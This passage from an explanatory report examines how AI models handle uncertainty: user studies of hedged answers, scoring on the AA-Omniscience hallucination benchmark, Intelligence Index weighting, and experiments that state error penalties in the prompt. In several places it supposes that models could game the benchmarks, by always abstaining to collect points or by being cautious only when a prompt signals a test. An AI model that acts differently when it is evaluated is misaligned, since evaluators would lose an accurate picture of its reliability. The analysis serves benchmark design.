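| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Intention to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

With first-person hedges, participants agreed with the AI less often and were right nearly nine points more often. They also wanted to use it less, although they didn't find it any less trustworthy. A preference vote is therefore likely to reflect the system's lower appeal but not the gain in accuracy. General hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures compared with plain answers, so it is still unclear whether some wording could keep the benefit without making the system less appealing.

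The hedges were on randomly chosen answers, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. This group was about as accurate on unhedged answers as on hedged ones, so an occasional hedge may have made people more careful in general.

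This benefit depends heavily on the AI's low accuracy. People working alone were right 74% of the time and the AI only 50%, so anything that made them rely on it less was likely to help. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, random hedges could have led people to abandon correct answers. Even with first-person hedges, participants did no better than those who had no AI, and they took about half a minute longer per question.

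If a model's hedges match its real confidence, users should be able to tell which answers to check. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 participants and answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read each model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

Participants who saw the models' normal explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

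The researchers then had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") and three lengths. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that explains its doubts at length could therefore sound more reliable than one that states them briefly.

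Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants also had to give their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these did not become more accurate. The questions were too hard for most of them. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

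The two studies' findings are fairly compatible. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could look things up, so expressed doubt gave them a reason to check the answer. In the other study, people learned that an answer was unreliable but had no better one to use. Expressed doubt probably improves decisions mainly when the user can consult another source or choose not to act.

The form of the warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens, on relations within an answer, and on the whole answer. Token-level marks made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they spotted more errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves. The first-person hedges had the opposite effect, so developers can't assume that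 every honest display of uncertainty will make users more careful.

### Whether users would leave

In September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation that users' dislike of doubt makes OpenAI's proposed remedy for hallucinations, confidence thresholds, commercially unworkable. In the essay, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing accepts that the thresholds would reduce hallucinations but expects that people used to confident answers to almost anything would soon leave if ChatGPT said it didn't know even 30% of the time.

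The satisfaction ratings partly support this. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusing 22% of the questions removed most of the benefit of giving a reason. Kim and colleagues' participants became less willing to use a system that hedged half its answers in the first person. But a lower rating on a five-point scale doesn't show that people would stop using a product, and neither study followed participants after the session.

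Companies that run chatbots could measure whether people stop using an assistant because it says "I don't know," but no such data appear to be public. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, to model how refusal policies affect market shares. Their estimates come from choices between two replies, not from records of people switching assistants.

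Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to measuring retention. The study uses two public collections of chat logs and relies on the fact that a model may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another. In one example, two users opened conversations with the model Vicuna-13b by making the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The user who got a refusal left, and the one who got an answer wrote again. Kireyev compared many such cases, adjusting statistically for the content and riskiness of the prompt, to estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance of another message.

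The study covers 15 models, some in more than one set of conversations. Of the 13 combinations of model and conversation set with enough data, seven showed a clear drop, ranging from 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17 points in the March 2023 version to 10 in the January 2024 version. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was close to zero.

We can learn little about abstention from these figures. Kireyev looked only at prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, and didn't separate policy refusals from answers that admitted a limit. The outcome is also hard to interpret, since a person may stop writing because the answer was all they needed, or continue in order to get around a refusal. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request.

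The study covers only single conversations. For longer-term effects, Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the users who left for good did so after a single failure to make progress. That fits Xing's prediction, but the banking study doesn't compare such failures with confident wrong answers, which can also drive customers away.

Xing's 30% figure may also be too high for ordinary use. It is about nine times the rate of technical refusals in Pasch's data, which was 3.2%. GPT-5-mini left most of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, unanswered, but it has little reason to say "I don't know" when someone asks it to shorten an email. How often an assistant would abstain under a given error penalty depends on what people ask it, and Xing's prediction is much weaker if the rate is 5%.

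The stakes also depend on the setting. Kim and colleagues mention the lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief containing fake court opinions from ChatGPT. A law firm or hospital suffers the consequences of such errors, so it has a reason to measure them before buying and to pay for a system that makes fewer. This argument is good for professional markets, though none of these studies observed businesses choosing a model. It is weaker for free consumer chatbots, whose users may never find out that an answer was wrong.

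Besides a confident guess or a bare "I don't know," an assistant can also give the part of the answer it is sure of, or a hedged best guess. In Pasch's data, technical disclaimers won 25% of their contests against ordinary replies, compared with 13% for technical refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to safety refusals, similarly found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the mildest. Those refusals concern content a model withholds on purpose, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people react when a model doesn't know the answer.

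Searching the web is often better still, because it can turn an abstention into a correct answer. It might have prevented many of the technical refusals in Pasch's data. But searching takes extra time and computing. Xing's other objection, in the essay that Stuff also published, is that computing costs favor fast, overconfident answers over slower ones that account for uncertainty. Xing accepts that cheaper computing may make such checks affordable, but notes that they would still cost more than guessing. Whether a company pays for them depends on how much its customers value a correct answer over a quick one.

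## AA-Omniscience: a public ranking that deducts points for wrong answers

Accuracy counts wrong answers and missing answers the same way, so a law firm that wants a model that makes few errors can't choose one by accuracy. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, launched a benchmark that separates the two. The company wrote in its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that scoring without a penalty for errors gives models and the labs that train them a reason to attempt every question. Kalai and colleagues had made the same argument two months earlier.

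### How the test works

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without web search. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how many points a wrong answer loses.

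A second language model sorts the replies into four groups. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the tested model isn't certain counts as not attempted. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and partially correct and not-attempted replies earn 0.

Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, the net score and a hallucination rate. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and w the share answered wrongly, the net score is c − w and

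hallucination rate = w / (1 − c).

The company multiplies the net score by 100 to give a scale from −100 to 100, and originally called the result the Omniscience Index. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are false, which is usually much lower. Any two of the measures determine the third.

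The grader treats some hedges as abstentions. Its instructions give the example of a model that says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". This reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. A model that first says it doesn't know can therefore add its best guesses without losing points, but it can't earn a point for a correct one.

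### The first ranking

Claude 4.1 Opus came first among 36 models, with a net score of 4.8. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were the only others above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate. In the table, the shares of wrong answers and the last two net scores come from the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
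|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku but ranked below it. That order depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to about 33%. GPT-5 would then score 14 and Haiku 5, while Claude 4.1 Opus would stay narrowly ahead of Grok 4.

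They suggest the smaller penalty because a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Among the models they tested, the lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

The low scores, including the one in fourth place, were partly a result of how Jackson and colleagues built the test. They had tried the questions on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough. On an easier set, the same models could all have scored well above zero. A net score is useful for comparing models on one set of questions, but a user can't tell from its sign whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job.

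### Where each measure misleads

Scores rose quickly over the following year. The next table compares five models on the original questions. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from VentureBeat, those for GPT-5.5 from an earlier copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, and those for the two newest models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The shares of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from the published measures, with partial answers counted as unanswered. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

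| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 42 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out, but it answered nearly every question, including most of those it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got two fewer questions right per hundred and about 15 fewer wrong. GPT-5.5 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about an eighth of a point.

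Models with similar net scores can differ just as much. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are one point apart, yet Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers and Argon left more than twice as many questions unanswered. Astra is the better choice for someone who can easily check answers. If each wrong answer loses three points, a penalty that might suit a hospital, Astra scores about 6 and Argon about 26.

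The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness to accuracy, since a model can lower it by refusing to answer. On an earlier copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. This tiny model can't know much, so it presumably got that rate by answering very few questions. When the company announced Argon's 15% rate, it called it the lowest among models that scored at least 45 on its general index, a cutoff that excludes tiny models like MiniCPM5-1B.

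A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and leaves 40 unanswered, for a rate of 20% (10 of the 50 it didn't get right). If it then learns the answers to 20 of the unanswered questions, the rate rises to 33% (10 of 30), even though it gives no more wrong answers than before. This makes the rate a poor way to compare models that know very different amounts.

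### Version 1.1 and the newest models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, corrected or clarified others, and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and the company warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

It again published a sample of the questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. At launch, this mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard, because developers hadn't yet had time to train on the public one. A later model that does much better on the public questions may have been trained on them.

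Before the November releases, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with a net score of 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Fable answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered. For Carbon, if c is the share answered correctly, then c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so c is about 0.586. Carbon therefore got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left about 37% unanswered.

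If a ranking deducts L points for each wrong answer, Fable scores 68 − 22L per hundred questions and Carbon scores about 58.6 − 4.6L. They tie when L is about 0.54. Because the company rounds its figures, the exact tie point could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60.

| Penalty L | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.54 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

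So Fable is the better choice when a wrong answer does no more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Fable's hallucination rate is 69%, but only about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. A person reading one of these models' answers would probably care most about the share of given answers that were wrong, which isn't one of the three headline measures.

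The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a much lower rate and attributes it to an update of 7 November. The company's page lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon, so Voss most likely confused the two Google models, though Carbon's result may have been corrected later. Voss also makes the mistake mentioned above of describing the figure as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates.

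Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the first version of the test and 4% on the second. The questions and the grading model both changed between versions, so a hallucination rate applies to one version of a test and isn't a fixed property of the model.

Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place for accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. At its rate, Astra would need an accuracy of about 71% to match Carbon's net score of 54.

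The Claude results are also harder to interpret because Fable 5 and its successors decline some requests on policy grounds, and a weaker model then answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index when Fable 5 was tested, mostly on science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answers, so the published scores reflect both models. Without those substitute answers, the AA-Omniscience grader would have counted a policy refusal as "not attempted", the same as an honest "I don't know". That would have lowered Fable's accuracy and hallucination rate, but neither change would have reflected how well it recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

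### The threshold inside the Intelligence Index

Far more people see Artificial Analysis' general ranking, the Intelligence Index, than the AA-Omniscience page. The index combines nine evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, into one score out of 100. For AA-Omniscience, the company enters accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) separately instead of using the net score.

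The weights for accuracy and non-hallucination have changed over time. Each counted for 6.25% in version 4.0, as VentureBeat reported. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set them at 8% for accuracy and 4% for non-hallucination in version 4.1. The current version, 5.0.1, uses 10% and 5%, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology page. AA-Omniscience's total weight has therefore risen from 12.5% to 15%, but accuracy now makes up two thirds of it, up from half.

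These weights create a confidence threshold, though not a fixed one. Let a be the share of questions on which the model abstains. Ignoring partial answers, the non-hallucination rate is a / (1 − c), so AA-Omniscience adds

10c + 5a / (1 − c)

points to the index. Now suppose the model stops abstaining on a very small share of questions, x, and answers them with a chance p of being right. Then c rises by px and a falls by x. The accuracy term gains 10px. The second term loses 5x / (1 − c) because there are fewer abstentions, and gains 5apx / (1 − c)² because fewer responses now fall outside the correct group. The total change is positive when

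p > (1 − c) / (2(1 − c)² + a).

For Carbon, with c at 0.586 and a at 0.369, the threshold is about 0.58, a little stricter than the 0.5 that the net score implies. For Fable 5.1, with c at 0.68 and a at 0.10, it is about 1.05, which no answer can meet because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a correct answer would slightly lower Fable's index score if it replaced an abstention. If Fable answered one more question per hundred correctly and abstained on one fewer, its contribution would fall from 8.36 to 8.35 points.

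This comes from the same quirk in the hallucination rate. Fable abstains so rarely that replacing an abstention with a correct answer sharply raises its hallucination rate, which cancels the gain in accuracy. The company rounds its figures, and the unrounded ones could put the threshold almost exactly at 1. Either way, the formula gives the most accurate model no reason to guess more and a strong reason to abstain more. If Fable declined to answer half of the questions it now gets wrong and lost no correct answers, it would gain about 1.7 points.

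The threshold applies only to small changes. If Fable abstained on every question, its contribution would fall from 8.4 points to 5.

A weak model could, however, gain by always abstaining. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of 0% and gets the full 5 points for non-hallucination. A model that attempts every question and gets 20% right gets only 2 points. To reach 5 without abstaining, it would have to get half the questions right. The net score is much less favorable to total abstention, but still ranks it higher, at 0, than answering everything with 20% accuracy, which scores −60.

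A developer of a small coding model could use this to gain three points on the index without improving anything users want. A simple fix would be to enter the net score instead of the two separate measures, which would give every model the same 50% threshold. A program that always abstained would still beat most 2025 models, but it would get no points for doing so if the company counted negative scores as negative.

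### The other 95% of the index

At most 5 of the index's 100 points reward a model for abstaining. The other eight evaluations account for 85 points and AA-Omniscience accuracy for 10, and none of these gives credit for an honest "I can't do this."

Models are asked to state their confidence on HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. The coding and science tests mostly run a program on the finished work and record a pass or a fail. AA-Briefcase, which consists of multi-week office projects, has a tool for abandoning a task, but the instructions reserve it for truly impossible tasks, not merely difficult ones.

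Two of the evaluations do punish certain mistakes. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks such as updating customer records, awards partial credit for each objective completed but gives 0 if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. A model that has done half the work can therefore lose its partial credit by taking a reckless next step. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, failing any essential check also brings the score to 0. But doing nothing earns 0 as well, so a model that hasn't started risks no points by trying.

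Artificial Analysis defended this difference in its 2025 announcement. It argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing a new software feature. The argument is reasonable when a test suite will catch the failure, but less convincing for a report or a spreadsheet, where the reader may not notice an invented figure.

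The company has addressed that problem in a legal test outside the index. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 gives models 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, such as drafting a memo from case documents. Three judge models check each piece of work against a list of criteria and the source documents. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

This rule removes the reward for a successful bluff, which is an improvement on tests where a persuasive fabrication can pass. It doesn't reward abstention, because handing in nothing also scores zero. The grader is still binary in the sense of the earlier proof, so a model with any chance of producing a clean memo should try. The rule has more effect on what the model puts in the memo. An invented citation fails the task even if the criteria didn't require one, so the model should leave out any optional citation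 it isn't sure of. If the criteria do require a citation, omitting it also fails the task.

### Whether developers have responded

Kalai and colleagues argued that separate hallucination tests can't do much as long as most influential tests reward guessing. AA-Omniscience weakens that claim somewhat, because it is a hallucination test that now affects a ranking in which very small differences decide the order. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the new Gemini model scores 61, Carbon 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 59.

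The 5 points for non-hallucination are large compared with these gaps. By the calculation above, AA-Omniscience adds about 10.3 points to Carbon's index score and 8.4 to Fable 5.1's, a lead of nearly 2 points for Carbon. If the whole 15% had gone to accuracy, Fable would have led by 1.4. GPT-6.2 Astra would gain 2.4 points if it cut its hallucination rate from 59% to Carbon's 11% without losing accuracy.

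Google's models have changed in the direction the test rewards. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, the hallucination rate on the original questions fell from 88% to 15%, but Argon's accuracy, the traditional measure, was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With the current weights, the two changes together add about 1.2 points to the index score.

The timing is consistent with the benchmark having influenced Google, but doesn't prove it. Google may have wanted fewer errors in its products, and some of the change could be a side effect of other training. The change also didn't continue, since Carbon, released a month after Argon, has a higher rate on version 1.1.

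OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with a strong incentive. On the original questions, its hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5, 51% for GPT-5.1, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Although the company employed most of the researchers behind the argument against accuracy scoring, its GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% on the newer questions, which means it guesses on more than half of what it doesn't know. The model still ranks second on the whole index; better coding or science scores can outweigh a penalty worth at most 5 points.

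Before it became part of the index, AA-Omniscience was just another specialized test. Its influence on developers probably comes mostly from its share of the headline score, which is small. This arguably supports Kalai and colleagues' main recommendation to change the scoring of the tests people already watch.

Developers could make the results more useful by reporting the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and left unanswered, as OpenAI's GPT-5 system card did for SimpleQA. A hospital and a casual user could then each apply the penalty for wrong answers that suits them. They can't do this with accuracy alone, or with a net score, as Astra and Argon show.

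Even a large drop in the hallucination rate on this benchmark might not carry over to ordinary use. The test prompt for every model includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, and few people write anything like that to a chatbot. A developer could train a model to abstain when a prompt includes such an instruction and to guess as before when it doesn't. Running the same 3,000 questions without the instruction would show how much of the improvement depends on it.

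## Stating the penalty in the question: the open-rubric experiment

AA-Omniscience tells models that a wrong answer is worse than admitting ignorance, but not how much worse. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A model could then guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they do, so a cautious model would no longer have to score lower on accuracy.

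### From confidence targets to open rubrics

In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggested adding a line to each test question, an idea they called "explicit confidence targets". The line might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For ordinary accuracy scoring, it would tell the model to make its best guess, as in an exam.

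Researchers had long used error penalties to study hallucination, but they mostly didn't tell the model about them. The preprint gives two reasons to state the penalty in the question. First, developers are unlikely to agree on the right penalty for every use, and a stated penalty allows objective grading even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. Second, when the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses does best if errors are unpenalized and a cautious one does best if they are heavily penalized, so no model can lead at every penalty unless it is always right. The preprint also recommends adding the penalty statement to tests people already follow, such as SWE-bench, instead of creating new hallucination tests.

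The 2026 *Nature* article calls such questions "open rubrics" and replaces the penalty with a reward. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below, for example, 75%, and that an abstention will count as 75% correct. As shown earlier, the penalty and the reward give the same threshold, and one score is a rescaling of the other, so models rank the same under both. At a threshold of 0.5, a net score of 0.18 becomes 0.59, and a program that always abstains goes from 0 to 0.5. Kalai and colleagues chose the reward because they found it easier to understand. In a small trial, penalties gave similar results.

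### The four-model experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether adding a simple safeguard against hallucination would raise or lower a developer's score. In February 2026, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with default settings, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers.

In the baseline condition, the model answers the question once. With the safeguard (the article's term is "mitigation"), it answers twice independently. The same model is then given the question and both answers, and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know". A model that is making up a date will often make up a different one the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

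They first asked the bare questions and scored the answers with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. Then they asked the questions again with each penalty rule stated. Abstaining is pointless at a stated penalty of 0, so in that case they changed the mitigation and had the model pick the better of its two answers.

Each cell in the table gives the baseline score, then the score with the mitigation.

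| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(There is some doubt about which OpenAI model this was. The article names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, lists GPT-5.2.)

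The first column of scores is plain accuracy, and the mitigation lowers it for all four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, this share fell from 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who published only accuracy would report the 7-point loss and omit the 30-point drop in errors.

### What stating the rule adds

A penalty of 1 point per error favors the mitigation for every model, even when the question doesn't state the penalty. Much smaller penalties would also favor it, from about 0.2 points per error for GPT-5 to about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Benchmark designers who only want to reward fewer hallucinations can therefore deduct points for errors without stating the penalty in the question.

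Stating the rule mainly changes the result at L = 0, where plain accuracy no longer penalizes a cautious system. This follows partly from the experiment's design, because the system picks between two answers at L = 0 instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two points there are therefore weak evidence for the original safeguard, but they do show that a developer could add it and still get a good accuracy score.

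Plain accuracy depends on both a model's knowledge and how often it guesses. When given only the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12 points below GPT-5 and Grok 4, and it left about a third of the questions unanswered. When the prompt told all the models to guess, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

The effect was larger for GPT-5-mini, which had trailed o4-mini on the bare questions because it left most of them blank. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini attempted nearly 62 more questions per hundred than before but got only about 6 more right. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had been leaving blank, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong.

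Stating a penalty of 1 also improved the baseline scores, most of all for Grok 4, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, so a program that always abstains would have scored higher. A score is negative exactly when the share of correct answers among those given is below the confidence threshold. At a penalty of 3, the models were told to answer only when at least 75% sure, but each was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered.

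The mitigation still helped at these penalties. Even without a stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro with the mitigation got about 61% right and 9% wrong, for a score of about 0.34 at a penalty of 3. Disagreement between two answers was a useful sign of errors, and telling the model the rule wasn't enough to make it use that information well.

### Whether models follow the number

In the *Nature* experiment, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Other researchers have found much weaker responses.

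In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for wrong answers, from 0.1 to 100 points, on Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks. Models almost never abstained, even when the penalty made abstaining the best choice for most questions. They would have scored better by following their own stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, answering is worthwhile only with at least 91% confidence, yet GPT-5-nano usually answered on Humanity's Last Exam while reporting an average confidence of about 51%. When the researchers applied the threshold to its stated confidence afterwards, its penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, mostly because low-confidence answers were counted as abstentions.

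One possible reason is that models can do the arithmetic but don't combine it with answering a question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), which the preprint credits as a forerunner, tested a rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could never gain points, yet the models refused only 6–42% of the questions on GPQA. When a pure gamble under the same rule replaced the question, they refused 93–99% of the time. Scores at high penalties improved when the models were given separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer. On medical exam questions with a penalty of 8, the average rose from −0.57 to −0.16. These models were of the GPT-4o generation, so newer ones may need less help.

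In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of the number from the effect of the wording. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon copied the rule from the *Nature* experiment, then added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

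| Stated threshold | Original wording | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The added line had a large effect, and the threshold had almost none. Under the original wording, abstention even fell slightly as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. On average, a model abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions, which is inconsistent if its confidence stayed the same. A researcher who looked only at the 91% might think these models were following the rule.

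Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found something similar in commercial models. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was the only good response. GPT-5-mini still picked a wrong option in about 13% of the cases it had reliably solved before, whether the stated penalty was half a point, one point or two. Telling the model that there might be no valid option had a larger effect, since the figure was 23.5% without that instruction.

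The reward and penalty versions may also affect models differently, even though they are mathematically equivalent. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of anything in its prompts. In its main setup, a correct answer scored 1, an error lost 1 and an abstention scored 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got about 65% of those right, up from 47% with no special instructions. But it averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. In Moon's experiment, by contrast, switching from a reward to a penalty at the 75% threshold raised abstention only from 20% to 24%.

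So stating the scoring rule in the question doesn't by itself make a model follow it. This is a problem for anyone hoping to fix hallucinations with a line in the prompt, but much less of a problem for using open rubrics as a test, since the test should detect these failures. The test does need several thresholds, because scores at a single threshold may mostly reflect the wording.

### Guessing on request and bluffing elsewhere

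Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to real use. They suggest that closed-rubric tests could vary the penalty by question, and that such tests would also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They add that assessing different harms is difficult.

As with AA-Omniscience, a developer could also train a model to be careful only when the prompt asks. One reply, from the article, is that models tested for accuracy on questions with no stated rule are always in exam mode. If the prompt states the scoring rule, a model can guess in exams and behave differently in conversation, as people do. Stating the rule removes a reason to bluff in conversation but doesn't reward honesty there. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions with no stated rule and guessed when told to, which shows that one model can do both.

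But a model trained to follow a stated threshold can stop following it after a small change to the prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to a stated threshold. At 75%, a threshold it had not seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. This was one small model and one training method, but a benchmark with fixed wording would have missed the problem, so benchmark designers should vary the wording of the rule.

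Hedged answers don't fit the scheme either, because a wrong answer gets the same penalty with or without a hedge. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but argue that it is still better than having only two categories. They also warn that stating exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

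Someone still has to choose the penalty, L. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a range of penalties, which is reasonable for researchers, but people who run a leaderboard have to combine the results into one ranking. The choice of penalty can change that ranking. In the *Nature* experiment, Grok 4's baseline score is just behind GPT-5's at a stated penalty of 0 and ahead at 1.

### Scoring stated confidence instead

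Another option is to have the model answer every question and state the probability that it is right. A scoring rule is called proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score. If the stated confidence is c, a correct answer costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c², so lower is better. For a model that believes it has a chance p of being right, the expected cost is

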